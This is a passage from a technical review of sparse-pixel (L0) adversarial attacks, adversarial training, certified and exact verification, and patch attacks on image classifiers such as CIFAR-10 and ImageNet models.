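Here N is the number of training images, L is the loss, and each perturbation δᵢ may change at most k pixels and must keep colours valid. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images it produces. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly when k is 20, so the network learns to resist the perturbations that the training attack finds.

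Zhong and Liu ran 20 steps of their Sparse-PGD attack on every batch of training images. Sparse-RS is often the stronger attack when it has thousands of queries, but with 20 it produced almost no robustness. They call the plain version of their training sAT. The other version, sTRADES, minimises

L(θ, x) + β · KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the loss on the unaltered image. The second, weighted by β, measures how much the attack changes the network's class probabilities.

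These are the two L0-trained models from the earlier comparisons, which kept 36.2% (sAT) and 61.7% (sTRADES) robust accuracy at 20 pixels. sTRADES was also more accurate on unaltered photographs, at 89.8% compared with 84.5% for sAT. The approach also works on larger images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT had 61.2% robust accuracy when an attacker could change 200 pixels, compared with 0% for an ordinary network.

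The best results came from training with a much larger budget than the one used in the test. Zhong and Liu trained sTRADES with six budgets and tested every model at 20 pixels:

| Pixels the training attack may change | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 20 pixels (%) | 34.0 | 39.7 | 54.5 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 55.5 |

A short attack often picks poor pixels. Letting it change more pixels makes it more likely to include the ones that a thorough 20-pixel attack would choose. The benefit shrinks past 120 pixels, perhaps because the training images become too damaged to learn from.

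Smaller details of the attack mattered almost as much. Sparse-PGD has two ways of computing its gradients, and choosing between them at random for each batch gave 61.7% robust accuracy, compared with 41.5% and 39.4% for using only one. Keeping the same pixels for ten steps before restarting, instead of three, raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%. A score for L0 adversarial training therefore reflects these settings as much as the general method.

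### Why one attack step is not enough

Training with 20 attack steps took more than five hours for a small CIFAR-10 network on one graphics card, and more than 13 days for a larger network on ImageNet-100. For other distances, researchers often save time by using a single attack step. Zhong, Huang and Liu tried this with a limit on the number of changed pixels in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), and robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

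In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. One network trained with a 20-pixel budget correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered test photographs and 90.4% of those altered by the one-step attack, so the attack was making the photographs easier to classify. Sparse-AutoAttack fooled the same network on every image.

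Under L2 and L-infinity limits, catastrophic overfitting usually comes from changes of the wrong size, so the network resists the full one-step change but may fail on a weaker version of it. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by gradually weakening the one-step changes. Accuracy never dropped below 69.1%, so the size of the changes did not explain why the attack failed. The pixels it changed were also almost entirely different from those that Sparse-AutoAttack changed. They conclude that the one-step attack fails mainly because it changes the wrong pixels. This is plausible because Sparse-PGD starts from random pixel scores, and a single update leaves little chance to correct them.

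Remedies developed for the other distances mostly adjust the size of the changes, and several left robust accuracy at or near zero. Training with a larger pixel budget improved the choice of pixels but made training unstable. A model trained by one-step sAT with a budget of 120 pixels classified only 32.5% of unaltered photographs correctly and had no robustness to Sparse-AutoAttack.

### A rough loss surface

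Zhong and colleagues argue that a pixel budget also makes training harder. Training changes the weights in small steps guided by the gradient of the loss, which works best when the gradient changes gradually. But in adversarial training, a small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the most harmful one, and the gradient can then jump.

Suppose δ₁ is the worst perturbation for weights θ₁, and δ₂ is the worst for θ₂. Under standard assumptions about how quickly the network's scores and their gradients can change, the gradients g₁ and g₂ of the worst-case loss satisfy

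‖g₁ − g₂‖ ≤ A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4C

where A, B and C are constants of the network. The first term shrinks to nothing as the two sets of weights approach each other. The second need not, because two nearly identical networks can have quite different weakest pixels.

Two perturbations within a pixel budget can be very far apart. If each completely changes 120 pixels and they share no pixels, they differ in 720 channel values, and their L2 distance can reach √720, or about 26.8. The largest possible L2 distance is about 6.9 under an L1 limit of 24, 3.5 under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and 1.0 under an L2 limit of 0.5.

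The inequality allows large jumps but does not prove that they happen. To look for them, Zhong and colleagues compared the training gradients produced by one-step and many-step attacks. These gradients were 15.8 apart on average with only one changed pixel, and less than 0.001 apart under each of the other limits. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the L0 network came from one-step sAT, which had collapsed, and the other networks came from methods that had not. Some of the roughness could be a result of the collapse, not its cause.

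Training with 20 attack steps provides better evidence. By default, sAT stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. When Zhong and colleagues removed this rule, the gradients grew much larger and training collapsed even with 20 steps. More attack steps therefore don't always prevent collapse on their own, and limiting the gradients appears to help.

### Soft labels and a trade-off loss

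Their remedy has two main parts. A soft label replaces "certainly a cat" with a set of probabilities, such as 90% cat and 10% spread over the other classes. Zhong and colleagues prove that this can lower the bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights, and never raises it. The trade-off loss mixes the losses on unaltered and altered images:

(1 − α) · L(θ, x) + α · max over δ of L(θ, x + δ)

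In the inequality above, this multiplies the B term by α and replaces 4C with 2(1 + α)C. At α = 0.5, the B term halves and 4C becomes 3C. A smaller α makes training even smoother but gives less weight to robustness.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested these ideas with one-step training. Self-adaptive training supplies soft labels by averaging the network's past predictions for each image. Random noise, a further addition, changes some pixels at random before the attack begins. The table gives robust accuracy at 20 pixels, in per cent.

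| One-step method | Alone | With noise | With self-adaptive labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0 | 0.3 | 29.3 | 43.8 |
| sAT with trade-off loss | 2.6 | 17.5 | 30.3 | 39.2 |
| sTRADES | 31.0 | 46.9 | 61.4 | 63.0 |

These results only partly fit the smoothness argument. According to the theory, a pixel budget is especially difficult because it allows large jumps between perturbations, and only the trade-off loss reduces the corresponding term. Yet the trade-off loss alone barely helped, while self-adaptive labels alone raised robust accuracy by 29 points. Softness alone doesn't explain that gain, because ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label by the same fixed amount, left robust accuracy at 0.0%.

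The best combination, which Zhong and colleagues call Fast-LS-l0, comes close to 20-step training in a fraction of the time:

| CIFAR-10 training | Time | Unaltered images (%) | 20 pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 steps | 5 h 16 min | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8 | 61.7 |
| sTRADES, 20 steps, with noise and self-adaptive labels | 5 h 22 min | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| Fast-LS-l0, one step | 50 min | 82.5 | 63.0 |

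Compared with plain 20-step sTRADES, Fast-LS-l0 gains 1.3 points at 20 pixels but loses 7.3 on unaltered photographs. Its robustness score may be more trustworthy, though, because Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS give similar results on it (67.2% and 65.4%). On plain sTRADES their results differ by about 20 points, a sign of gradient masking.

The gap between one-step and multi-step training depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-100 with 200 changed pixels, the one-step method Fast-LS-l0 reached 72.4% after 44 hours of training, while the best 20-step model reached 77.8% after 360 hours. On a set of traffic signs, the best one-step and multi-step models were about ten points apart.

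Changing the network had a larger effect than adding attack steps. On CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels, Fast-LS-l0 reached 78.6% with ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, at about the size of a ResNet-18, but only 58.9% with a small Swin Transformer. All these scores were measured with Sparse-AutoAttack. The newer GRS attack lowered the score of plain sTRADES by about three more points, so the other scores may also be somewhat too high.

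### A certificate from randomly kept pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain a guarantee by hiding most of the image from the network. Their classifier works by voting:

1. Keep r pixels chosen at random and mark all the others as missing.
2. Classify what remains, using a network trained on images with missing pixels.
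3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most common label.

An attacker who changes k pixels can affect a vote only if at least one of them is among the r pixels kept. If the image has d pixels, there are C(d, r) ways to choose which to keep, where C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from d. Of these, C(d − k, r) avoid every changed pixel. The chance that a random choice includes a changed pixel is therefore

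Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r)

When the choice avoids them all, the network receives exactly the same input before and after the attack, and its vote cannot change. An attack can therefore take away at most a share Δ of the votes from the correct label. If that label starts with a share p, it keeps at least p − Δ, and it still has a majority if

p > 0.5 + Δ

The proof doesn't depend on how the network works. It holds even if the attacker knows all the weights, and it covers every choice of k pixels and every colour the attacker could give them.

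For a CIFAR-10 photograph, d is 1,024. If the classifier keeps 75 pixels, the numbers are:

| Changed pixels (k) | Largest share of votes affected (Δ) | Share needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 76.3% |
| 7 | 41.4% | 91.4% |
| 8 | 45.7% | 95.7% |
| 9 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | impossible |

There are too many possible choices of pixels to run the network on all of them, so Levine and Feizi estimate p from 10,000 random choices. If the network gives the correct label for 9,500 of them, p is at least about 94.6% with 95% confidence. This bound certifies the image against any change to seven pixels, but not eight.

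The last row of the table shows a limit of the method. With 75 pixels kept, even a network that never made a mistake could not be certified against ten changed pixels. Keeping fewer pixels raises the number of changes that can be certified, but the network sees less of the image. To certify a photograph against 20 changed pixels, the classifier can keep at most 34 pixels, about 3% of the image, and if it keeps 34, the correct label needs 99.4% of the votes.

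### How far the certificates reach

Levine and Feizi summarise their results with the median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels at which at least half of the test images are certified to keep the correct label.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Unaltered images (%) | Median certified radius (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2 | 4 |
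| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0 | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5 | 11 |

Comparable networks without this protection reach 93.0% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and 76.2% on ImageNet. The ImageNet radius of 16 pixels is a smaller share of the picture (0.03%) than the CIFAR-10 radius of seven (0.7%).

With 1,000 pixels kept on ImageNet, the images certified for the correct label had a median radius of 33 pixels, and the formula's maximum is 34. A better network would therefore certify more images but could hardly extend the radius of those already certified. A larger radius requires keeping fewer pixels or finding a different proof.

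Marking the hidden pixels as missing was itself a substantial improvement over replacing them with random colours, as Lee and colleagues did in a method developed at about the same time. With random colours, the network could not distinguish real pixels from replaced ones. The method's median certified radius on ImageNet was one colour channel of one pixel.

The median gives little information about larger budgets. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports results for a budget of 25 pixels, close to the usual 20-pixel test. When randomised ablation kept 25 pixels of each image, it certified 13.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs against any change to 25 pixels. When it kept 50 or more, it certified none, which follows from the formula.

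Pal and colleagues' box-based classifier obtained better certificates than randomised ablation at most budgets, though only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It trades some robustness at large budgets for better accuracy at small ones, which a single median would not show.

### Exact verification of a few pixels

Randomised ablation certifies a new voting classifier, which needs thousands of network runs for each prediction. Exact verification instead tries to determine whether changing k pixels of a given image can alter the label an existing network assigns it. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixel positions to rule out.

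*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of checks by verifying larger blocks of pixels. If no change to the pixels in a block can change the label, then no change to a smaller set inside that block can either. Every possible set of k pixels must lie inside at least one block. For example, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, so three checks replace six. The paper's program, CoVerD, predicts which collection of blocks will take the least time to verify and splits any block it cannot verify.

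Letting every pixel in the block vary can make a proof fail unnecessarily, since the attacker may change only k of them. Verifiers usually replace the network with a simpler linear function that never exceeds the correct label's lead over a rival label. If this function stays above zero for every allowed change, the rival cannot win. Suppose its value is 0.9 on the original image, the attacker may change any two pixels of a five-pixel block, and changes to the individual pixels can lower it by up to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The proof fails if all five pixels may vary, because the value can fall to −0.3. Subtracting only the two largest drops leaves 0.1, which is enough to prove that the rival cannot win.

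Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, extended this tighter calculation to colour images and built it into CoVerD. They also described the smallest convex set that contains all the allowed images for any starting image, not just the black one discussed earlier. The L1 limit of k still applies, but distances are rescaled so that moving a pixel all the way to either end of its range counts as 1. Each pixel must also stay within its range. Otherwise, an attacker could use the whole L1 limit on the most influential pixel, which would lower the function in the example by 2 × 0.5, and the proof would fail again. On the hardest benchmarks, the tighter bound made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster.

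FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues published in November 2026, can instead divide the problem by fixing one pixel at a time. For example, it may start by trying to prove the model robust to every set of changes that includes pixel 12. If the proof fails, the program fixes a second pixel and tries again. If it has fixed all k positions and still has no proof, it passes the case to an exact solver, which either completes the proof or returns an adversarial example. The program samples some of these subproblems in advance to choose whether to start this way or with blocks.

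Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, usually on 100 images each, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They left out images that the network misclassified or that a known attack could cause it to misclassify within the pixel budget.

| Changed pixels | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining images verified (%) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 |

At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 cases. CoVerD with the tighter bound verified 375, and the original CoVerD verified 100.

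Nearly all of these cases involve small greyscale images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The only CIFAR-10 test used ten photographs, a budget of three pixels and a network with 4,852 neurons. FocusBranch verified four of the five photographs that remained after the exclusions. This is the best exact result among these verifiers on colour photographs, but the network is much smaller than a ResNet-18 and the budget is well below 20 pixels.

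### What a score and a certificate each guarantee

A model's certified accuracy is a lower limit on its true robust accuracy, and its accuracy under an attack is an upper limit. When both exist for the same model, the true value is known only to lie between them. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified their voting classifier against changes to a median of eight pixels, while an attack on a sample of 275 images needed a median of 31 pixels to defeat it, so the smallest harmful change for a typical image lies somewhere between those two figures.

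Exact verification can sometimes determine a network's robust accuracy on a set of test images. In the FocusBranch tests, one MNIST network classified 94 of 100 images correctly. Attacks had already found five-pixel changes that caused misclassification for 27 of those 94, and FocusBranch proved that none existed for the other 67, so robust accuracy on the 100 images is exactly 67%. For another network at six pixels, FocusBranch proved 13 images safe and left 46 undecided, so robust accuracy could be anywhere from 13% to 59%.

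For sTRADES at 20 pixels, only the upper limit of 61.7% is known. Randomised ablation cannot supply a lower limit, because it certifies its own voting classifier, and the exact verifiers cannot yet handle a network or a budget of that size. A stronger attack could still lower the 61.7%, so it cannot be compared directly with the 13.3% that randomised ablation certified at 25 pixels. The 13.3% is guaranteed, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

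A certificate for 25 pixels covers every arrangement of them, including a solid, sticker-like five-by-five square anywhere in the image file. But if Sparse-AutoAttack fails to fool a model by changing up to 20 pixels of a photograph, a 20-pixel rectangle may still fool it, because the attack may never have tried one.

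## Testing whether L0 robustness carries over to patches

A solid 20-pixel patch is one way to change 20 pixels, so a model that no 20-pixel change can fool also withstands every 20-pixel patch. This is the strongest argument for treating L0 robustness as a stand-in for robustness to stickers. But it requires robustness to every possible change, and most papers report only accuracy against particular attacks. One ImageNet-100 model had 61.2% robust accuracy against 200 scattered pixels and only 10.0% when the attacker had to put its 200 pixels in two solid squares.

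### What the containment argument guarantees

Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, describe patch attacks as a sub-setting of sparse attacks. Let A be a model's true robust accuracy when an attacker may change any k pixels, and let P be its true robust accuracy against patches of at most k pixels. Every image that survives all k-pixel changes also survives all of these patches, so

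A ≤ P

This holds only if both figures describe the same model and the same images. The patch, or all the patches together, must cover no more than k pixels at the resolution the model receives. The two counts must use the same unit, because a guarantee against 20 changed channel values covers a full-colour patch of only six pixels.

A model that resists patches can still be vulnerable to the same number of scattered pixels. Suppose a classifier cuts a CIFAR-10 photograph into 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, classifies each block separately and returns the most common label. If 44 blocks get the right label and 20 get the same wrong one, a 5 by 5 patch cannot change the result, because it overlaps at most four blocks. Changing one pixel in each of 25 correctly labelled blocks could leave only 19 blocks with the right label and 45 with the wrong one.

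A patch attack that changes at most k pixels is also an L0 attack, so a certificate against any k changed pixels holds in full for such patches. A score under a scattered-pixel attack is only an upper limit on A, the worst-case accuracy over all k-pixel changes, so it guarantees nothing about P, the worst-case accuracy over patches within the same budget. The score under a patch attack within that budget is also an upper limit on A. If it is lower than the scattered-pixel score, the scattered-pixel score overestimates A.

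### How Sparse-PGD places patches

A patch attack's budget is its group L0 count, the fewest rows, squares or other groups that cover all the changed pixels. Finding that number is difficult in general when groups overlap, so Zhong and Liu let Sparse-PGD choose the groups itself and count the ones it has chosen. This count is never lower than the true one, so the attack cannot exceed its budget. With fewer than five 3 by 3 patches, the two counts differ by less than 5% on average.

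The scattered-pixel version of Sparse-PGD gives every pixel a score and changes the pixels with the highest scores. The patch version scores positions instead:

1. Give a score to every position the patch could take. A 3 by 3 patch has 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 photograph.
2. Choose the positions with the highest scores, up to the number of patches allowed.
3. Mark the pixels that the patches cover at those positions. A pixel under two patches counts once.
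4. Apply the stored colour changes to the marked pixels and run the model.
5. For every position, add up the predicted gains from all the pixels the patch would cover there, and use the total to update that position's score.

Suppose the predicted gains from changing each of five pixels in a row are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. An attacker who may change any three pixels picks the first, third and fourth, for a total of 0.9. A patch three pixels long can go in three positions, with totals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, so an attacker using one covers the last three pixels. If the predictions are exact, the scattered attack always does at least as well as the patch, because an attacker who may change any three pixels can also choose three adjacent ones.

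The same procedure can place hearts, stars or letters. Zhong and Liu also made the steps for colours and positions a twentieth of the size used for scattered pixels, and had the attack draw new random scores after the positions stayed the same for 50 steps instead of three.

### Patches within the scattered-pixel budget

For each kind of patch, Zhong and Liu tested three models: one without adversarial training, one trained against scattered pixels (L0-trained), and one trained against that kind of patch. They also tested whole rows of pixels. The L0-trained model is sTRADES for CIFAR-10 and sAT for ImageNet-100. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under Sparse-AutoAttack.

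| Change | Pixels | No adversarial training | L0-trained | Trained on this shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scattered | 20 | 0.0 | 61.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 18 | 1.7 | 46.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 25 | 1.7 | 26.7 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | ≤ 1.0 | ≤ 54.6 | ≤ 77.3 |
| ImageNet-100, scattered | 200 | 0.0 | 61.2 | – |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 200 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 35.8 |
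| ImageNet-100, one 14×14 patch | 196 | 1.7 | 14.6 | 39.6 |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2 | 65.8 | 76.6 |

For the CIFAR-10 row, the figures come from the strongest single attack, and the combination can only lower them.

The 5 by 5 patch and both rows exceed the scattered-pixel budgets, so containment does not apply to them. In the other three patch tests, which fall within the budgets, the L0-trained model did worse than it did against scattered pixels. This would be impossible if the scattered-pixel scores were correct. It follows from Zhong and Liu's figures that the scattered-pixel search missed many successful attacks and that its scores overstate the models' true L0 robustness, though they do not draw this conclusion themselves.

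On ImageNet-100, 61.2% and 10.0% of 500 test images are 306 and 50 images. If both tests used the same images, the scattered-pixel search missed a successful change of 200 pixels or fewer on at least 256 of them. On CIFAR-10, the two small patches show that the sTRADES model's true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%, well below the 55.3% measured with an early version of GRS, the strongest scattered-pixel attack on this model.

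This inference assumes that the two tests used the same models and images. The models are almost certainly the same, because their network designs match and so do their accuracies on unaltered images (89.8% for CIFAR-10 and 86.2% for ImageNet-100). Zhong and Liu used 500 ImageNet-100 images in each test but do not say whether they were the same 500. If they were not, sampling error could explain a difference of a few points, but not one of 51 points.

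The 14 by 14 test needs more caution. With 500 images, every score should be a multiple of 0.2%, but the untrained model's 1.7% is not. Most of that model's scores under the individual attacks also match those from the CIFAR-10 test with a 5 by 5 patch, which suggests a copying error. The L0-trained model's 14.6% is a multiple of 0.2%, and the test with two 10 by 10 patches supports the same conclusion on its own.

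These results suggest an easy improvement to L0 testing. A tester with a budget of 20 pixels can add patches of up to 20 pixels to the usual attacks. Doing so can considerably change how two models compare. On ImageNet-100, another model that Zhong and Liu trained with the older PGD0 attack had 1.8% robust accuracy against scattered pixels. The sAT model led it by 59.4 points in that test, but the patch test shows that its true lead is at most 10.0 points.

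### Why the scattered-pixel attacks missed these patches

Zhong and Liu attribute the L0-trained models' weakness to a limit of adversarial training, which does not maintain robustness to types of perturbation absent from training. This may seem to conflict with the containment argument, because L0 training formally covers patches. The training attack could change 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on ImageNet-100, more than any patch in the table contains.

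But these networks were trained only on the perturbations that Sparse-PGD found in 20 steps from random positions. If it changed 120 random pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the chance that they would include a complete 3 by 3 square is about three in a million. The gradient updates can bring pixels together, but nothing in the method encourages this, so solid patches were probably rare in the training images even though the training budget allowed them. The attacks used for testing also begin with scattered pixels, so they had little chance of finding the weakness that training had left. Zhong and Liu's explanation accounts for this weakness, but the networks still scored highly because the search was limited.

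The results of the individual attacks on the L0-trained models support this account. The table includes a patch attack introduced in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020). Sparse-AutoAttack does not use this attack.

| Change | Sparse-RS | Rao and colleagues' attack | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
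| CIFAR-10, 20 scattered pixels | 61.8 | – | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 65.5 | 60.0 | 46.9 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 56.4 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one row | 83.1 | – | 54.6 | 65.0 |
| ImageNet-100, 200 scattered pixels | 61.4 | – | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 27.8 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 33.0 |
| ImageNet-100, one 14×14 patch | 28.3 | 10.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 |
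| ImageNet-100, one row | 78.6 | – | 65.8 | 73.8 |

Random search was the strongest attack with scattered pixels, but projected Sparse-PGD, a gradient method, beat it in every patch test. On ImageNet-100, projected Sparse-PGD left 78.0% robust accuracy with scattered pixels and 10.6% with two patches. The model's gradients were therefore much more useful for finding harmful squares than for finding harmful scattered pixels. The patch version also took smaller steps, which may explain part of the difference.

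Whether the contradiction appears also depends on the attack used. A tester who ran only Sparse-RS on the CIFAR-10 model would have measured 61.8% for 20 scattered pixels and 65.5% for two patches. Both figures fit the containment argument, but they overstate the model's robustness. Even Sparse-AutoAttack was not always the strongest test, since Rao and colleagues' attack reduced the 14 by 14 score from 14.6% to 10.2%.

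### How much protection remains

L0 training still helped against patches. With two 3 by 3 patches on CIFAR-10, it raised measured robust accuracy from 1.7% to 46.7%, or 64% of the gain from training on such patches. With one 5 by 5 patch, it achieved 46% of the gain from patch training. With two 10 by 10 patches on ImageNet-100, it raised measured robust accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.0%, or 19% of the gain from patch training.

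The difference between the datasets may come from how densely the training attack changes an image. Changing 120 pixels at random on CIFAR-10 alters, on average, about one of the 9 pixels in a 3 by 3 square. Changing 1,200 pixels on ImageNet-100 alters only 2.4 of the 100 pixels in a 10 by 10 square, so the network rarely has to classify an image that is missing the content of a large local area.

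The results for rows fit this explanation. A row covers more pixels than the patches, yet the L0-trained models resisted it much better, at up to 54.6% on CIFAR-10 and 65.8% on ImageNet-100. For these models, the arrangement of the changed pixels therefore mattered more than their number. Each changed pixel in a row has unchanged pixels directly above and below it, while most pixels in a 10 by 10 square have none nearby.

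The patch-trained models were slightly less accurate on unaltered images than the L0-trained models, so accuracy on those images does not explain their advantage. The two CIFAR-10 patch models scored 87.9% and 89.5%, and the two ImageNet-100 patch models scored 80.0% and 81.6%. However, the patch-trained models' robustness scores may be too high. For the ImageNet-100 model trained against two 10 by 10 patches, robust accuracy was 35.8% under projected Sparse-PGD and at least 62.8% under every other attack. When one attack is so much stronger than the rest, a further attack may lower the score again.

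### Scattered and clustered changes on other networks

Measured results on networks without L0 training usually follow the order that containment predicts. Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks with scattered pixels, 2 by 2 patches and 4 by 4 patches, using much the same method for each. They begin by changing every pixel, test random subsets of the changes to estimate how much each pixel contributes, and discard the least useful pixels in stages until the rest fit the budget. For patches, they keep the most useful squares instead.

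With 128 pixels, the scattered version fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every image. At the same pixel counts, Nemcovsky and colleagues found that 2 by 2 patches succeeded somewhat less often, and 4 by 4 patches even less often. The gap between scattered pixels and patches was larger on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where the scattered attack needed 224 pixels to succeed on every image.

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* reports how many pixels an attacker must change when the number is not fixed in advance. To cause any wrong label on a small CIFAR-10 network, its attack changed 6 pixels when they could be anywhere and 15 when they had to be grouped. It changed 98 and 666 pixels on an ImageNet ResNet-152, and 211 and 860 on a vision transformer. The grouped attack is designed to use few groups rather than few pixels, so its counts probably overstate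 how many extra pixels clustering requires. Another grouped attack needed only 374 pixels on the transformer.

In models without L0 training, scattered pixels usually do more harm than the same number of pixels in a patch. The opposite is true of Zhong and Liu's models, which suggests that L0 training removed many of the weaknesses that scattered-pixel attacks find easily, but fewer of the ones that patches exploit.

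### A defence designed for L0 attacks

In 2018, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas proposed a different kind of L0 defence, which uses a sparse Fourier transform to clean an image before the network classifies it. Most photographs are largely smooth, so a limited number of waves of different frequencies can describe them well, but a few drastically changed pixels do not fit that description. The defence keeps the strongest waves as its estimate of the photograph, treats the values that differ most from this estimate as the attacker's changes, removes those changes, and repeats the process.

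Rao and colleagues tested it against 8 by 8 patches on CIFAR-10. They set the defence to keep 500 wave coefficients and allow for 192 changed values, the number of channel values in such a patch (8 × 8 × 3). A second version cleaned the image in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks trained on cleaned images but not on adversarial ones.

Rao and colleagues' attack uses the model's gradients to adjust a patch's colours. After each adjustment, it tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right, and makes the best of these moves if it raises the loss. The patch must stay outside the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it does not simply cover the object. For each image, they ran 30 attempts of 100 steps and three of 1,000 steps, and counted the image as misclassified if any attempt succeeded.

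The defended networks labelled 87.2% and 88.9% of unaltered photographs correctly. When the attack could choose the best of the four directions for each move, their robust accuracy fell to 3.3% and 9.4%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network. The block version did better on German traffic signs, where its robust accuracy was 20.4%, compared with 1.2% for an ordinary network. Rao and colleagues conclude that the defence does not improve robustness, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but slightly harsh for the traffic signs.

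The successful patches show that the defended networks were not robust to 192 changed values, the number the defence was set to handle. Each patch changed at most that many values, so it was itself an L0 attack within the limit. The result is therefore not a case of L0 robustness failing to carry over to patches. Rao and colleagues also note that other researchers had already questioned the defence's robustness to L0 attacks.

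Training on patches protected against them much better than L0 training did. Rao and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of unaltered images and images with patches whose positions the attack had optimised. The network kept 54.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89.4% on traffic signs, and its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs rose slightly, from 90.3% to 91.2%. Zhong and Liu's L0-trained model kept only 26.7% against a 5 by 5 patch, which has fewer than half as many pixels as Rao's patches. However, the smaller patch could cover the centre of the photograph, and Rao's could not.

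Patch attacks need long searches too. One of Rao and colleagues' networks, trained on randomly placed patches, had 83.6% robust accuracy after an attack of 10 steps, 81.9% after 100 and 42.8% after 1,000. Many testers would have concluded from the small drop between 10 and 100 steps that the attack had stopped improving.

### The same number of pixels in different arrangements

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) bears on the ranking claim because it compared two kinds of network under scattered and clustered changes. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into squares and combines information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. DeiT-S, the transformer in the main comparison, uses 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Researchers also call these squares "patches", but "tiles" avoids confusion with adversarial patches.

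Fu and colleagues fixed the number of pixels the attacker could change and varied the number of tiles those pixels could be in. With about 250 pixels and one tile, the attacker can change almost the whole tile. With all 196 tiles, the attack is an ordinary scattered-pixel attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 2,500 ImageNet photographs for DeiT-S and ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size. Neither model had adversarial training.

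| Tiles available | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, 25 pixels | 69.0 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-50, 25 pixels | 57.0 | 48.0 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| DeiT-S, 250 pixels | 7.9 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50, 250 pixels | 24.0 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With a budget of 250 pixels, ResNet-50 is more robust when the changes fill one tile, and DeiT-S is more robust when they can go anywhere. The order switches between 8 and 16 tiles, where both scores are close to zero. The reversal is clearer at about 200 pixels, where ResNet-50 leads 26.5% to 16.6% with one tile and DeiT-S leads 6.8% to 0.4% with all tiles. Two larger networks did not switch order at 200 pixels but did at 300.

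This is inconclusive evidence against the ranking claim, at least for networks of different designs. More tiles give the attacker more options, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the number of tiles increases. Yet in the table, ResNet-50's measured robust accuracy at 25 pixels rises from 38.5% with 32 tiles to 49.2% with all 196. The wider search must have missed a successful attack on at least one photograph in ten, even though the network had no adversarial training. DeiT-S's lead against scattered pixels may shrink or disappear under a stronger attack.

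The patch results have a similar weakness. Fu and colleagues chose the tile for ResNet-50 by how strongly its pixels affected the output, without trying every position, so a better-placed patch could reduce that network's lead. The low scores are more reliable. DeiT-S is certainly vulnerable to one solid tile, and ResNet-50 to 200 scattered pixels.

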